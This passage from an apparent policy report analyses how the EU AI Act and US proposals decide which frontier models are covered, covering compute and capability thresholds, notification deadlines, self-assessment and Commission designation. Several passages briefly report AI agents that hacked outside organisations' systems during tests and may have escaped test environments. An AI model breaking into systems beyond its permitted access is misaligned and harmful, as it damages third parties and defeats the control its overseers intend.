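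They could do so through an **advance ruling**, a binding answer about a particular case. Under EU customs law, for example, an importer describes its goods, and the authority's decision on how to classify them binds both sides for three years. Three years would be far too long for an AI model, so a ruling could last until the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. It could also become invalid if the developer had left out relevant results. Before training, an authority could rule only on a plan, and the ruling would hold only if the finished model scored about as expected. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests something similar, in which technically knowledgeable regulators quickly exempt companies from unnecessary audits. Advance rulings require expert staff, but Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so the number of hard cases might stay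 manageable.

With a **grace period**, a developer's duties begin some time after its model meets the capability threshold. This suits duties that take time to set up, such as publishing a safety policy or hiring an auditor. It works poorly for urgent duties, because the model may be released before they begin. For example, SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release, so a 90-day period starting that day would have ended 68 days after the release.

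**Duties that start only after a finding** give the most certainty, because a developer can't break them before an official tells it that they apply. The AI Act works this way under point (b). But the authority has to find the model and prove its case, and the model may be on the market in the meantime. This approach also differs from letting officials act without published criteria. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". If ARI is right, those developers are told that they can't release a model but not which criteria it failed.

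Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if a dangerous test result brings new duties, a developer has a reason not to run the test. Better notice would not solve this problem, and waiting for an official finding makes it worse, because officials have little evidence to examine if the developer never tests. To counter this, the law would have to require a basic set of tests from every developer in a wider group, and treat a missing result as a reason to presume that the model is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan still cautiously accept that duties might follow when a model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities.

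### California's view of evaluation thresholds

In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues called thresholds based on the results of risk evaluations "promising" because they match what a law against misuse is meant to control. They also warned of "practical issues" and did not present these thresholds as ready for use.

Measurement was a difficulty, as well as timing. They expected arguments over details to stall the law unless there was broad agreement on how to measure a capability, and they asked which evaluations were trustworthy enough.

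They value outsiders' ability to repeat an evaluation, because self-classification can fail. They cite earlier AI rules in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. Compliance was so rare that researchers called the result "null compliance".

To make evaluation thresholds usable, they recommended learning from the tests that the American and British AI institutes run before release, agreeing on which risks to track, and having third parties audit the results. Since then, tests on AISI's simulated networks have come to show fairly clearly whether a model can carry out some cyber attacks. In biology, it is about as unclear as before which tests to trust. California could therefore adopt a cyber threshold sooner than a biological one.

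### Combining capability with other criteria

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute to filter models and capability to decide which ones to designate. Under this approach, strong models below the compute line escape testing, while developers of weak models above it must pay for tests. The law can also impose precautionary duties before training and lift them if the tests show they are unnecessary. During the negotiations over the AI Act, Bas's *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* proposed a definition that would cover almost the same models: those with a wide range of high capabilities "resulting from a resource-intensive training process". Bas advised against benchmark thresholds for the time being because nobody had a robust method.

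A law that covers models with either high capability or high compute, as the AI Act does on the Commission's reading, catches capable models trained with little compute that a compute filter would miss. It also means that every developer below the compute threshold has to check whether its model is capable enough to be covered. By Hobbhahn and colleagues' rule of thumb, running six benchmarks would require at most $6,000 and 18 days of one person's work. That is a small burden if the regulator has published the protocol, but a much larger one if the developer must hire lawyers to guess which benchmarks count.

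Requiring **both capability and revenue** gives small companies certainty. A company with $40 million in revenue would know at the start of the year that a $500 million threshold did not apply to it, whatever it planned to train. But the rule would not protect the public from a small company's dangerous model, which could spread widely before the company's revenue reached the threshold. SB 53 limits this problem by giving smaller developers lighter duties instead of none, and a capability-based rule could do the same.

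**Entity-based regulation** applies duties to a company based on its own characteristics. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company can tell from its budget whether it is covered. Nobody has to decide whether an update counts as a new model, because the developer reports major changes whatever it calls them. The duties can also cover risks that no model test would reveal, such as the theft of a secret training method or sabotage by an employee.

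Companies could try to avoid the trigger by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking and labour law, and that the trick would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models from companies well behind the frontier. Their approach therefore suits a law about how the largest laboratories behave, but a law meant to identify every model that can help make a weapon needs another trigger.

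### Within a year of the best

Industry definitions of frontier AI handle the moving threshold differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a similar one-year limit but applies it to whole AI systems and relies on general benchmarks alone. The Forum also accepts assessments of high-risk capabilities, so a general-purpose model that excels only at cyber attacks might meet its definition.

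A one-year delay would give developers more legal certainty. A developer planning a release in September 2027 already knows most of the models its own will be compared with, because they are the ones on the market in September 2026. It can test them while it plans its own. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the models used for comparison could change the week before release. A regulator could publish the list of comparison models, which would leave little to interpret. The Institute for Law & AI describes a similar arrangement in American chemicals law, where a substance counts as new if it is not on a list that the environmental agency maintains.

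But a delay measured in time gives odd results when the pace of progress changes, as *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges. In the earlier example, invented models scored 50, 65 and 80 in successive years. When the third appears, the line is at 65. If no model beats 80 for a year, the line rises to 80, and every model scoring between 65 and 80 leaves the class although none has become safer. The paper also concedes that imperfect proxies such as compute and revenue can be more predictable for companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among its many listed authors, though the paper states that being listed does not imply agreement with every claim.

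### One cheap, strong model under each design

Suppose a company with $40 million in revenue spends $150 million a year on AI research. It trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs about $2.8 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Tests show that the model performs as well as the best one released nine months earlier, and better than anything from a year ago. In every row that uses capability, the threshold is the performance of the best model from a year ago.

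| Design | Condition | Covered? | When the developer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Before training |
| Compute as filter, then capability | Over 10²⁵ FLOP and at the line | No, and no test required | Before training |
| Capability or compute | At the line or over 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | After testing |
| Capability and revenue | At the line and over $500 million | No | At the start of the year |
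| Entity-based | Over $1 billion a year on AI research | No | When it sets its budget |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | No more than a year behind the best | Yes | Line known a year ahead, score after testing |
| Frontier Model Forum | Better than all models widely deployed for 12 months | Yes | Line known a year ahead, score after testing |
| Capability, with duties after a finding | At the line, by official decision | Yes, from the decision | When the authority decides |

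Such a model is realistic. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's base version performed on a par with the much larger V4-Pro in the company's own tests. The model uses at most 16 billion parameters per token. V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training the smaller model would pass 10²⁵ FLOP only after about 104 trillion tokens, seven times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was pre-trained on. Reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data would add to the total compute. The comparison with V4-Pro shows a gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show how close the model comes to other companies' best models.

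In the table, every design that tells developers before training whether a model is covered fails to cover the one in question, because the facts a company knows that early are its compute, budget and revenue, and here all three are small. A legislator who wants to cover such models has to accept that their developers will learn the answer late, but can shorten the delay from months to weeks with a published protocol and a year-old reference model. The $6,000 in tests would add about 0.2% to the cost of the model's training compute.

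Protecting the model from theft remains difficult because a developer gets its test results only after it has stored the finished model on whatever systems it had, and no grace period or ruling can bring back a stolen copy. The law could require basic security from any developer whose own forecast puts a planned model near the capability threshold. Because the developer makes this forecast itself, the regulator would need to see it before training begins.

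## How developers assess, notify and contest

The AI Act already requires developers to send the Commission one forecast before training, although it covers compute rather than capability. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission when a model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1)(a). In the same notification, the developer may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the arguments don't convince the Commission, the model keeps its systemic-risk classification. This account follows the European Commission's *Article 52* page as of 27 July 2026.

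The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give the practical details, mainly in sections 2.3.2 and 2.3.3 and the annex. In May 2026, the download page still offered that text and listed no later version.

### Estimating before the run

Before the large pre-training run starts, the developer should estimate the model's total training compute. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts any method and describes two. The first multiplies the number of processors *N*, the time they run *L*, their top speed *H* and the share of that speed they actually reach *U*:

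*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

The second method counts six operations per parameter for each token of training data. With either method, the estimate may be off by up to 30%. A developer that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith could therefore use 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and its estimate would still have been acceptable. It would have to notify as soon as it expected to exceed the threshold.

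A developer's compute total includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If the developer generates 100 synthetic examples for a private training set and keeps the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, synthetic data that anyone can download, and the training of separate models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. If it distils a smaller model from a larger one, it counts the compute used to generate the larger model's answers but may leave out the much greater amount used to train the larger model.

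These rules settle two of the three questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about compute. Compute used to generate private synthetic data counts, and compute used for failed experiments doesn't if people only learned lessons from them. The guidelines don't mention the third question, whether to count work repeated after a crash. A developer could reasonably exclude the lost steps because they contribute nothing to the finished model. It should write that assumption down, since the Commission expects a record of how the developer reached its figure.

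### When the two weeks begin

The developer must notify "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission reads the second phrase broadly, so a developer may have to notify once it can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. Recital 112 supports this reading, since it says that developers allocate computing power in advance. Under a literal reading, the phrase would hardly ever apply before training, because a company can always cancel a run or cut it short. A developer can't delay the deadline by delaying the calculation, because the Commission expects an estimate before the run starts. If the developer finishes the estimate two months before the run, the two weeks start then.

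A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must track its compute use for as long as the model exists, because its own later fine-tuning adds to the total. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁵ in SB 1047. The hypothetical virology model, fine-tuned for $70,000, would not trigger a notification under either rule.

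The notification can be short. The Commission wants the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a description of the method, including any approximations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, developers e-mail the notification to the AI Office, which has practical guidance for them.

### Arguing that the model is an exception

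Under Article 52(2), the developer presents its arguments "with its notification". If the notification is due before training, the developer has to argue about a model that does not exist yet, so the Commission accepts forecasts, including benchmark scores predicted from smaller models. It also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's design and size, the training data and methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can handle at once. Article 52 does not give developers a second opportunity to present arguments if the model turns out weaker than they predicted.

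Most developers will probably argue that their model lacks high-impact capabilities. They have the burden of proof, and the standard is high. Article 52 requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, and the Commission's guidelines add that they must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word comes from the text of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. For the AI Act, it appears only in the guidelines, which do not bind the courts, so a developer with good but not overwhelming evidence would have grounds to object to it.

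The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It would have counted this against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training compute was nearly four times the threshold, even though the model's benchmark scores are good evidence that it was not among the most advanced in early 2025. Counting the excess makes little sense once a model has reliable test results, because compute matters here only as evidence of the capability that the tests measure directly. It makes more sense before training, when the alternative is a forecast by the developer.

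A developer can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out safeguards as grounds for this argument and gives no example of grounds it would accept. The argument might work for a model that matched the most advanced models only at generating video and could not write or program.

Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft of its decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. Meanwhile, the developer must meet all the duties for systemic-risk models, because presenting arguments doesn't suspend them. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the developer, apparently not retroactively, so a developer that ignored them while waiting would still have broken the law.

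After an acceptance, the developer has to notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was substantially incomplete or misleading. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

### An example from budget to release

A hypothetical company plans to release a model in the EU in 2027. On 11 January it approves the computing budget, and its engineers add up the expected compute.

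| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8,000 processors × 30 days × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second × 40% | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded examples | 2 operations × 100 billion parameters × 7 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Reinforcement learning | Company's plan | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Total to report | | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training. Pre-training alone would have stayed below the threshold. The company generates the synthetic data in February, pre-trains in March and begins 40 days of reinforcement learning on 5 April.

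| Date in 2027 | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP | The two weeks begin |
| 25 January | | Last day to notify and to present arguments |
| 12 April | Actual compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties for systemic-risk models begin |
| 1 June | The company releases the model | Duties continue, since the Commission has not decided |
| 30 June | The company learns that the Commission accepts its arguments | Duties end |
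| 6 September | More training greatly improves the model | The company has to notify again |

A company that waited until its compute actually passed the threshold would have notified by 26 April, three months late.

In January the company can support its argument only with a forecast. Its previous model used a tenth of the new model's compute and scores 1.2 on Ho and colleagues' original scale. Their formula predicts that ten times the compute will add at most 0.46 units, which would bring the new model to at most 1.66. GPT-5, released in 2025, scores 2.65, almost two years of frontier progress ahead of that. The argument is strong if the company keeps its old methods. But if it also plans to distil from a much better model, the formula no longer applies, and the Commission should ask for test results from partly trained versions before it decides.

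The duties for systemic-risk models begin on 12 April because the Commission dates them from the moment the model meets the condition. However, the Commission expects developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, which it considers to begin with pre-training. A cautious company would start protecting the model from theft on 1 March, when it could first be stolen.

### Judging a model below 10²⁵

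A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its own records. But if the model used less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer can find out whether it has high-impact capabilities only by comparing it with other companies' models. The developer has to either test those models as a customer, usually with their safeguards on and without knowing which settings bring out their best performance, or rely on scores those companies published.

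The law is unclear about whether a developer must notify the Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities but is below the compute threshold. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines bases the duty to notify on compute alone. This has some support in recital 112, which connects notification with thresholds known in advance. But Article 52(1) requires notification whenever a model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a), which is about capabilities. The Commission's short summary above the article, which has no legal force, also mentions "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities". The article's wording is the stronger argument, because a recital can't narrow what an article requires.

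A developer that relies on the guidelines is unlikely to be fined, because the Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri*, the pipe cartel case, that the Commission may not simply depart from guidelines it has published. A developer with a strong model below the threshold could still contact the AI Office voluntarily, since the office encourages informal cooperation during training. The developer would also be wise to keep dated test results, because it may already have the duties even if it does not have to announce them.

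If the Commission did require notification based on capability, a small team could miss the two-week deadline while it was still testing. The two weeks start when the model meets the condition, whether or not the developer knows. By Hobbhahn and colleagues' rule of thumb, one person might need 18 days to run their six benchmarks. A fairer rule would start the two weeks when the developer has its results and set a separate deadline for testing.

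In Ho and colleagues' formula, a 30% error in compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln 1.3, or about 0.04 units of capability, which is roughly a month of progress at the frontier. Choosing a different reference model can have a far larger effect, as it did in the table of 33 models. Two honest developers with equally good models could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake that the Commission could easily prove.

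### Whether developers should judge their own models

Before training, only the developer knows what it is about to build. The developer can also test partly trained versions, switch off safeguards and read the model's hidden reasoning, which outsiders can rarely do. It can do this quickly, whereas an outside tester such as SecureBio may receive a model only weeks before release.

The cost of testing is a weaker argument for self-assessment than it seems. If 36 people worked 220 days a year on nothing else, they could run the six general benchmarks on about 440 models, at 18 person-days per model. A regulator could therefore do this basic testing itself if it knew which models to test and had access to them, but it could not run laboratory trials itself.

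Developers that assess their own models profit from a favourable answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-assessment in other industries. Hiring outside testers only partly solves the problem, because developers can strongly influence when the tests happen, what they cover and whether anyone publishes the results. The first version of SB 1047 also used self-certification, but it made a false certificate perjury.

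A developer can also mislead a regulator by submitting only the lowest of several genuine scores, without lying or training the model to score low. In the earlier example of a test with random error, a model whose true score was 0.1 above the line scored below it 22% of the time. If its developer ran five tests with different questions and submitted only the lowest score, that score would fall below the line 71% of the time. In the EU, the Commission can reverse an acceptance based on substantially incomplete information, which is a partial remedy. A requirement to submit every completed test would work better, because the developer could no longer claim that it had thought the other four unimportant.

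The worst outcome is silence, as under New York's earlier AI rules, because the regulator then has nothing to check.

The main EU penalty for failing to notify the Commission is a fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with less than €500 million in turnover, which could ruin a start-up with €40 million in turnover. But the fine deters a company only if it expects the Commission to find out. If a company saved €3 million by staying silent and expected a €15 million fine if caught, staying silent would be profitable on average whenever the chance of discovery was below one in five. The Commission can also designate a model that the developer failed to report. The developer's duties then date back to when the model met the condition, so it will probably have broken several of them as well.

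Whistleblowers make the Commission more likely to discover that a developer failed to notify it. A training run above 10²⁵ FLOP involves engineers, finance staff and often a cloud company, and any of them may know that the developer should have done so. The Commission has launched a tool through which technology workers can report violations confidentially, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Whistleblowers help less when the question is what a model can do, because they can reveal hidden test results, but there may be none if the company never ran the tests.

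Independent audits could fill part of that gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor to audits that can rule out significant deception. According to the paper, the first level is the best of current practice and the top two are not yet feasible. So no audit available today could guarantee that a developer had not hidden a stronger model or a worse result. Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them. To limit this conflict, the paper recommends that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited.

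The Commission can also check a developer's assessment by requesting information or testing the model. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers how developers must give the Commission access and how it appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. But the Commission recognises in its guidelines that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. Two competent testers could then disagree about whether a developer had assessed its model correctly.

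Self-assessment backed by fines is good enough for compute, because there are records and the arithmetic is simple. It will work for capability only once the Commission prescribes the tests and repeats some of them, because otherwise a developer can defend almost any conclusion about a model near the frontier.

### What the Commission has done so far

Developers that were already training a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025, or planning to, had until 16 August to notify the Commission if they meant to release it in the EU after 2 August. For the first year the Commission could decide on their arguments but could not impose fines, so a developer that missed the deadline faced no immediate financial risk. It could still be fined if it had not complied by 2 August 2026.

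The Commission used its new enforcement powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in dealings with the AI Office, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but the earlier date must be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used the powers that week.

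Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them. The Commission left out some developers because it had been in close contact with them for months. It asked the recipients how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Mätzler confirms that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions.

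The reported safety questions are about how developers manage risk, not whether a model belongs in the class. The answers could still expose a classification mistake, although a company that nobody suspects will not receive a request. A developer can hardly describe its strongest model to the Commission without revealing how strong it is.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", and it is not entirely clear whether a company can be fined for ignoring one. According to Euractiv, the Commission would first send a second request and could fine the company only if it ignored that too. According to Mondaq, ignoring any request is punishable, with the same maximum fine as for failing to notify. Either way, a false or misleading answer can lead to a fine.

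The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The EU also announced 38 additional staff for the whole office, according to Financial Express, but it is unclear how many of them will test models. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing. Tens of models are expected above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the evaluation unit would have about one person per model, enough for spot checks but not for close supervision of every developer.

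Neither Euractiv nor Mondaq mentions a developer accused of failing to notify, but this is only weak evidence that every developer has complied. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but not the notifications it receives, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a notification was late.

There is some evidence that companies report bad news. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission before they told the public that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But the victims might have spoken up anyway, whereas nobody outside the company would notice if a developer decided that a strong model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP was just below the frontier.

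### Published user numbers

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, online platforms and search engines must regularly publish how many people use them in the EU, and the Commission designates those with at least 45 million monthly users. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to receive that status. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI had reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU for the six months to 31 March, more than three times the threshold.

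This designation applies to ChatGPT as a service, so it doesn't change GPT-6.2 Astra's status under the AI Act. A model with few users could be in the AI Act's class even if no service built on it meets the other law's threshold. OpenAI has four months from notification to meet the additional duties for ChatGPT, which include reducing systemic risks and undergoing a yearly audit by an outside firm.

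OpenAI counted its own users, so the Digital Services Act also depends on self-assessment. But a company only has to report a number, and the Commission decides what follows from it. The threshold is the same for every company and does not depend on what competitors do. Because the numbers are public, journalists and competitors can question a count that looks too low. Cases can still be close. Roblox, designated on the same day, had estimated 46.6 million users, and a count 4% lower would have put it below the threshold. The procedure is also slow. ChatGPT's additional duties begin about nine months after the period in which OpenAI counted its users.

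The AI Act could adopt the same division of work. Every developer of a general-purpose model above a modest size would report its training compute and all its results on prescribed benchmarks twice a year. The Commission could then compare the reports, so developers would not have to decide whether their own models were among the most advanced. Developers might reasonably object to publishing their compute, which can reveal how they train their models, so they could file that figure confidentially and publish only the test results. A false report would be easier to punish than a mistaken opinion about what "most advanced" means, and the Commission could look first at developers that failed to report.

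## How the Commission designates a model on its own initiative

Under Article 52, in the text as amended to 27 July 2026, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model without waiting for a report from its developer in two situations. Article 52(1) covers a model that presents systemic risks but whose developer never notified the Commission. Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) cover a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a), the provision on high-impact capabilities.

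| | Unreported model, Article 52(1) | Equivalent model, Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission must establish | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Equivalent capabilities or impact, judged by Annex XIII |
| When the duties begin | When the model met the condition | With the decision |
| Has the developer broken a duty? | Usually, by not notifying | No |
| Can it ask for reassessment after six months? | The Act doesn't provide for it | Yes |

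Article 52(1) seems to let the Commission designate an unreported general-purpose model only if it has high-impact capabilities, since the rest of the paragraph concerns such models. The text granting the power mentions only "systemic risks", but reading it to cover any risky model would let the Commission skip the criteria in Annex XIII whenever it liked.

The Commission could probably use either provision to designate a model that matches the best models but took only 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Article 52(4) would be fairer, because under the Commission's own guidelines the developer did not have to notify it.

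### The scientific panel and the power to test

The Commission can act on its own information or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. It has appointed 60 independent experts to the panel for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026).

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it meets the conditions in Article 51. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and the panel's reasons, and it can include information the panel gathered itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* page, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 lets the Commission decide whether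 to use its powers.

Article 52(4) oddly refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, even though alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51 seem intended for classifying models. The omission makes little difference, because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

An alert matters more for testing. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the documents the developer supplied are insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of models "with systemic risk". The first purpose fits a model that a developer should have reported, but neither fits a model that might be equivalent, because its developer has broken no duty and the model is not yet classed as having systemic risk. After an alert, however, Article 90 lets the Commission use all the powers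 in that part of the Act, including evaluation, to assess the matter. If the Commission wants inside access to a model before designating it as equivalent, it would be safest to have an alert first. Without one, it can still test a model on the market as any customer would.

Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the Board, which represents the member states. It may also begin with a "structured dialogue" about the developer's tests and safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then allows the Commission to request access to the model's weights (its parameters), its source code and the computers that host it. This access can extend to everything the developer's employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, which would keep hidden test questions out of the developer's records.

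When the Commission appoints outside experts, it has to consider their contracts with any AI company over at least the previous 12 months. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly, and the rules on appointments don't stop it from choosing the people who wrote the alert. It would do better to choose others, because a developer could fairly complain if the same people wrote the alert and tested its model.

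The same regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, but only if it finds on first examination that the developer has infringed the Act. A developer whose model is merely equivalent has no safety duties to breach until the Commission designates the model, so in an emergency the Commission would have to designate it before ordering these measures.

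### Seven criteria without weights

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account when it decides whether a model is equivalent.

| Criterion | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Developer's records, or the files of an open model | Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Number of tokens | Quality has no agreed unit |
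| (c) Training compute, or its cost, duration or energy use | FLOP, from the developer's records | Methods improve, so the same compute buys more |
| (d) Types of input and output, with state-of-the-art thresholds for each | List what the model accepts and produces, and compare it with the best of its type | Nobody has set the thresholds |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | General benchmarks, tests on new tasks, time horizons | Results depend on the program around the model |
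| (f) High impact on the internal market due to reach | Registered business users in the EU, with a presumption from 10,000 | Downloads need no registration |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Accounts held by the services that offer the model | The annex gives no number |

Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, according to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* page. Neither the recital nor the annex weights the criteria or sets how many a model must meet, so two officials with the same file could reach opposite decisions, each supported by some of the criteria.

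The Commission should weight the criteria rather than count how many a model meets. Training compute depends mainly on the numbers of parameters and tokens, so criteria (a) to (c) largely measure the same thing. A model far above 10²⁵ FLOP is already presumed to be in the class, so the Commission will mostly need Article 52(4) for models with modest compute. Criteria (a) to (c) count against designating those models, so the Commission should treat them as background and give the most weight to the evaluations under (e).

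The Act also leaves unclear what a model must be equivalent to. Article 51(1)(b) refers back to the high-impact capabilities in point (a), so the comparison is with the most advanced models. But recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, compares the model with those "captured by the set threshold", which could be a much lower standard. Llama 3.1 405B was above the compute threshold, yet DeepSeek-V3 outscored it with far less compute. Under the recital's wording, DeepSeek-V3 had equivalent capabilities even if neither model was among the most advanced. The article prevails over the recital, though the Commission could cite the recital in a close case.

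The Commission can reduce the uncertainty by using delegated acts under Article 52(4) to specify and update the criteria. For example, it could state which evaluations count under (e) and what result is enough.

### Reassessment and the public list

A developer whose model the Commission has designated as equivalent must wait at least six months after the decision before asking for reassessment. If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, the developer can apply from 1 September 2027. If the Commission reassesses the model and confirms the designation on 1 December, the developer can apply again from 1 June 2028. The Commission must take each request into account but does not have to reassess the model.

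The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. A sharp fall in the number of users would qualify, and the release of much stronger models probably would too. An argument that the Commission was wrong from the start would not qualify and belongs in court. The case is less clear if a developer discovers eight months later that the original test was faulty, because the developer would have to argue that the discovery is a new reason even though the fault is old.

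Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of all models with systemic risk, however they were classified, and to keep it up to date. The Commission may withhold trade secrets. That exception could justify leaving out a model's training compute, but it would hardly justify leaving out the name of a product that millions of people use. A list would help other developers, who now have to guess which models to compare their own with.

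The public record up to December 2026 appears to contain no such list, no designation under either provision and no qualified alert. The missing list is the most surprising of these, because developers have had to notify since August 2025. Alerts may have been issued without being made public, since Article 90 does not require anyone to publish them. The panel has also had little time to issue any. It first met shortly before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times, and first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

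The Commission's most prominent inquiry so far concerns conduct. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. This also matters for designation because, whatever a model did during tests, the Commission can't designate it if a model that a company has only tested internally is not yet a general-purpose model under the Act.

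Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, the Commission has designated 28 platforms and search engines, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Those designations depend mostly on user numbers, but the Commission still had to use some judgement in deciding that a chatbot that searches the web is a search engine.

### ESM3: is a protein model general-purpose?

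There is no designation to study yet, so the best available case is a proposed one. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Commission should designate the protein-design model ESM3, but concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. It has versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Researchers can download the smallest for free, while the larger two run behind the developer's safety filters.

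Qureshi and colleagues report that the smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, was trained on 771 billion tokens using 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That can't be right if the model saw each token once, because at six operations per parameter per token, training would take only 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The published figure almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which would reach it in between two and three passes through the data. The correction matters because the smallest version, which can be downloaded, worries them most, and it would need about 15 passes to reach even 10²³ FLOP, the Commission's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model.

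Both routes to designation apply only to general-purpose models, so ESM3 must first count as one. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality", the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and suitability for many downstream systems. ESM3 clearly meets the last condition, since other software can use its output to screen mutations or rank candidate proteins. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data itself), so on a literal reading even the smallest ESM3 counts as general.

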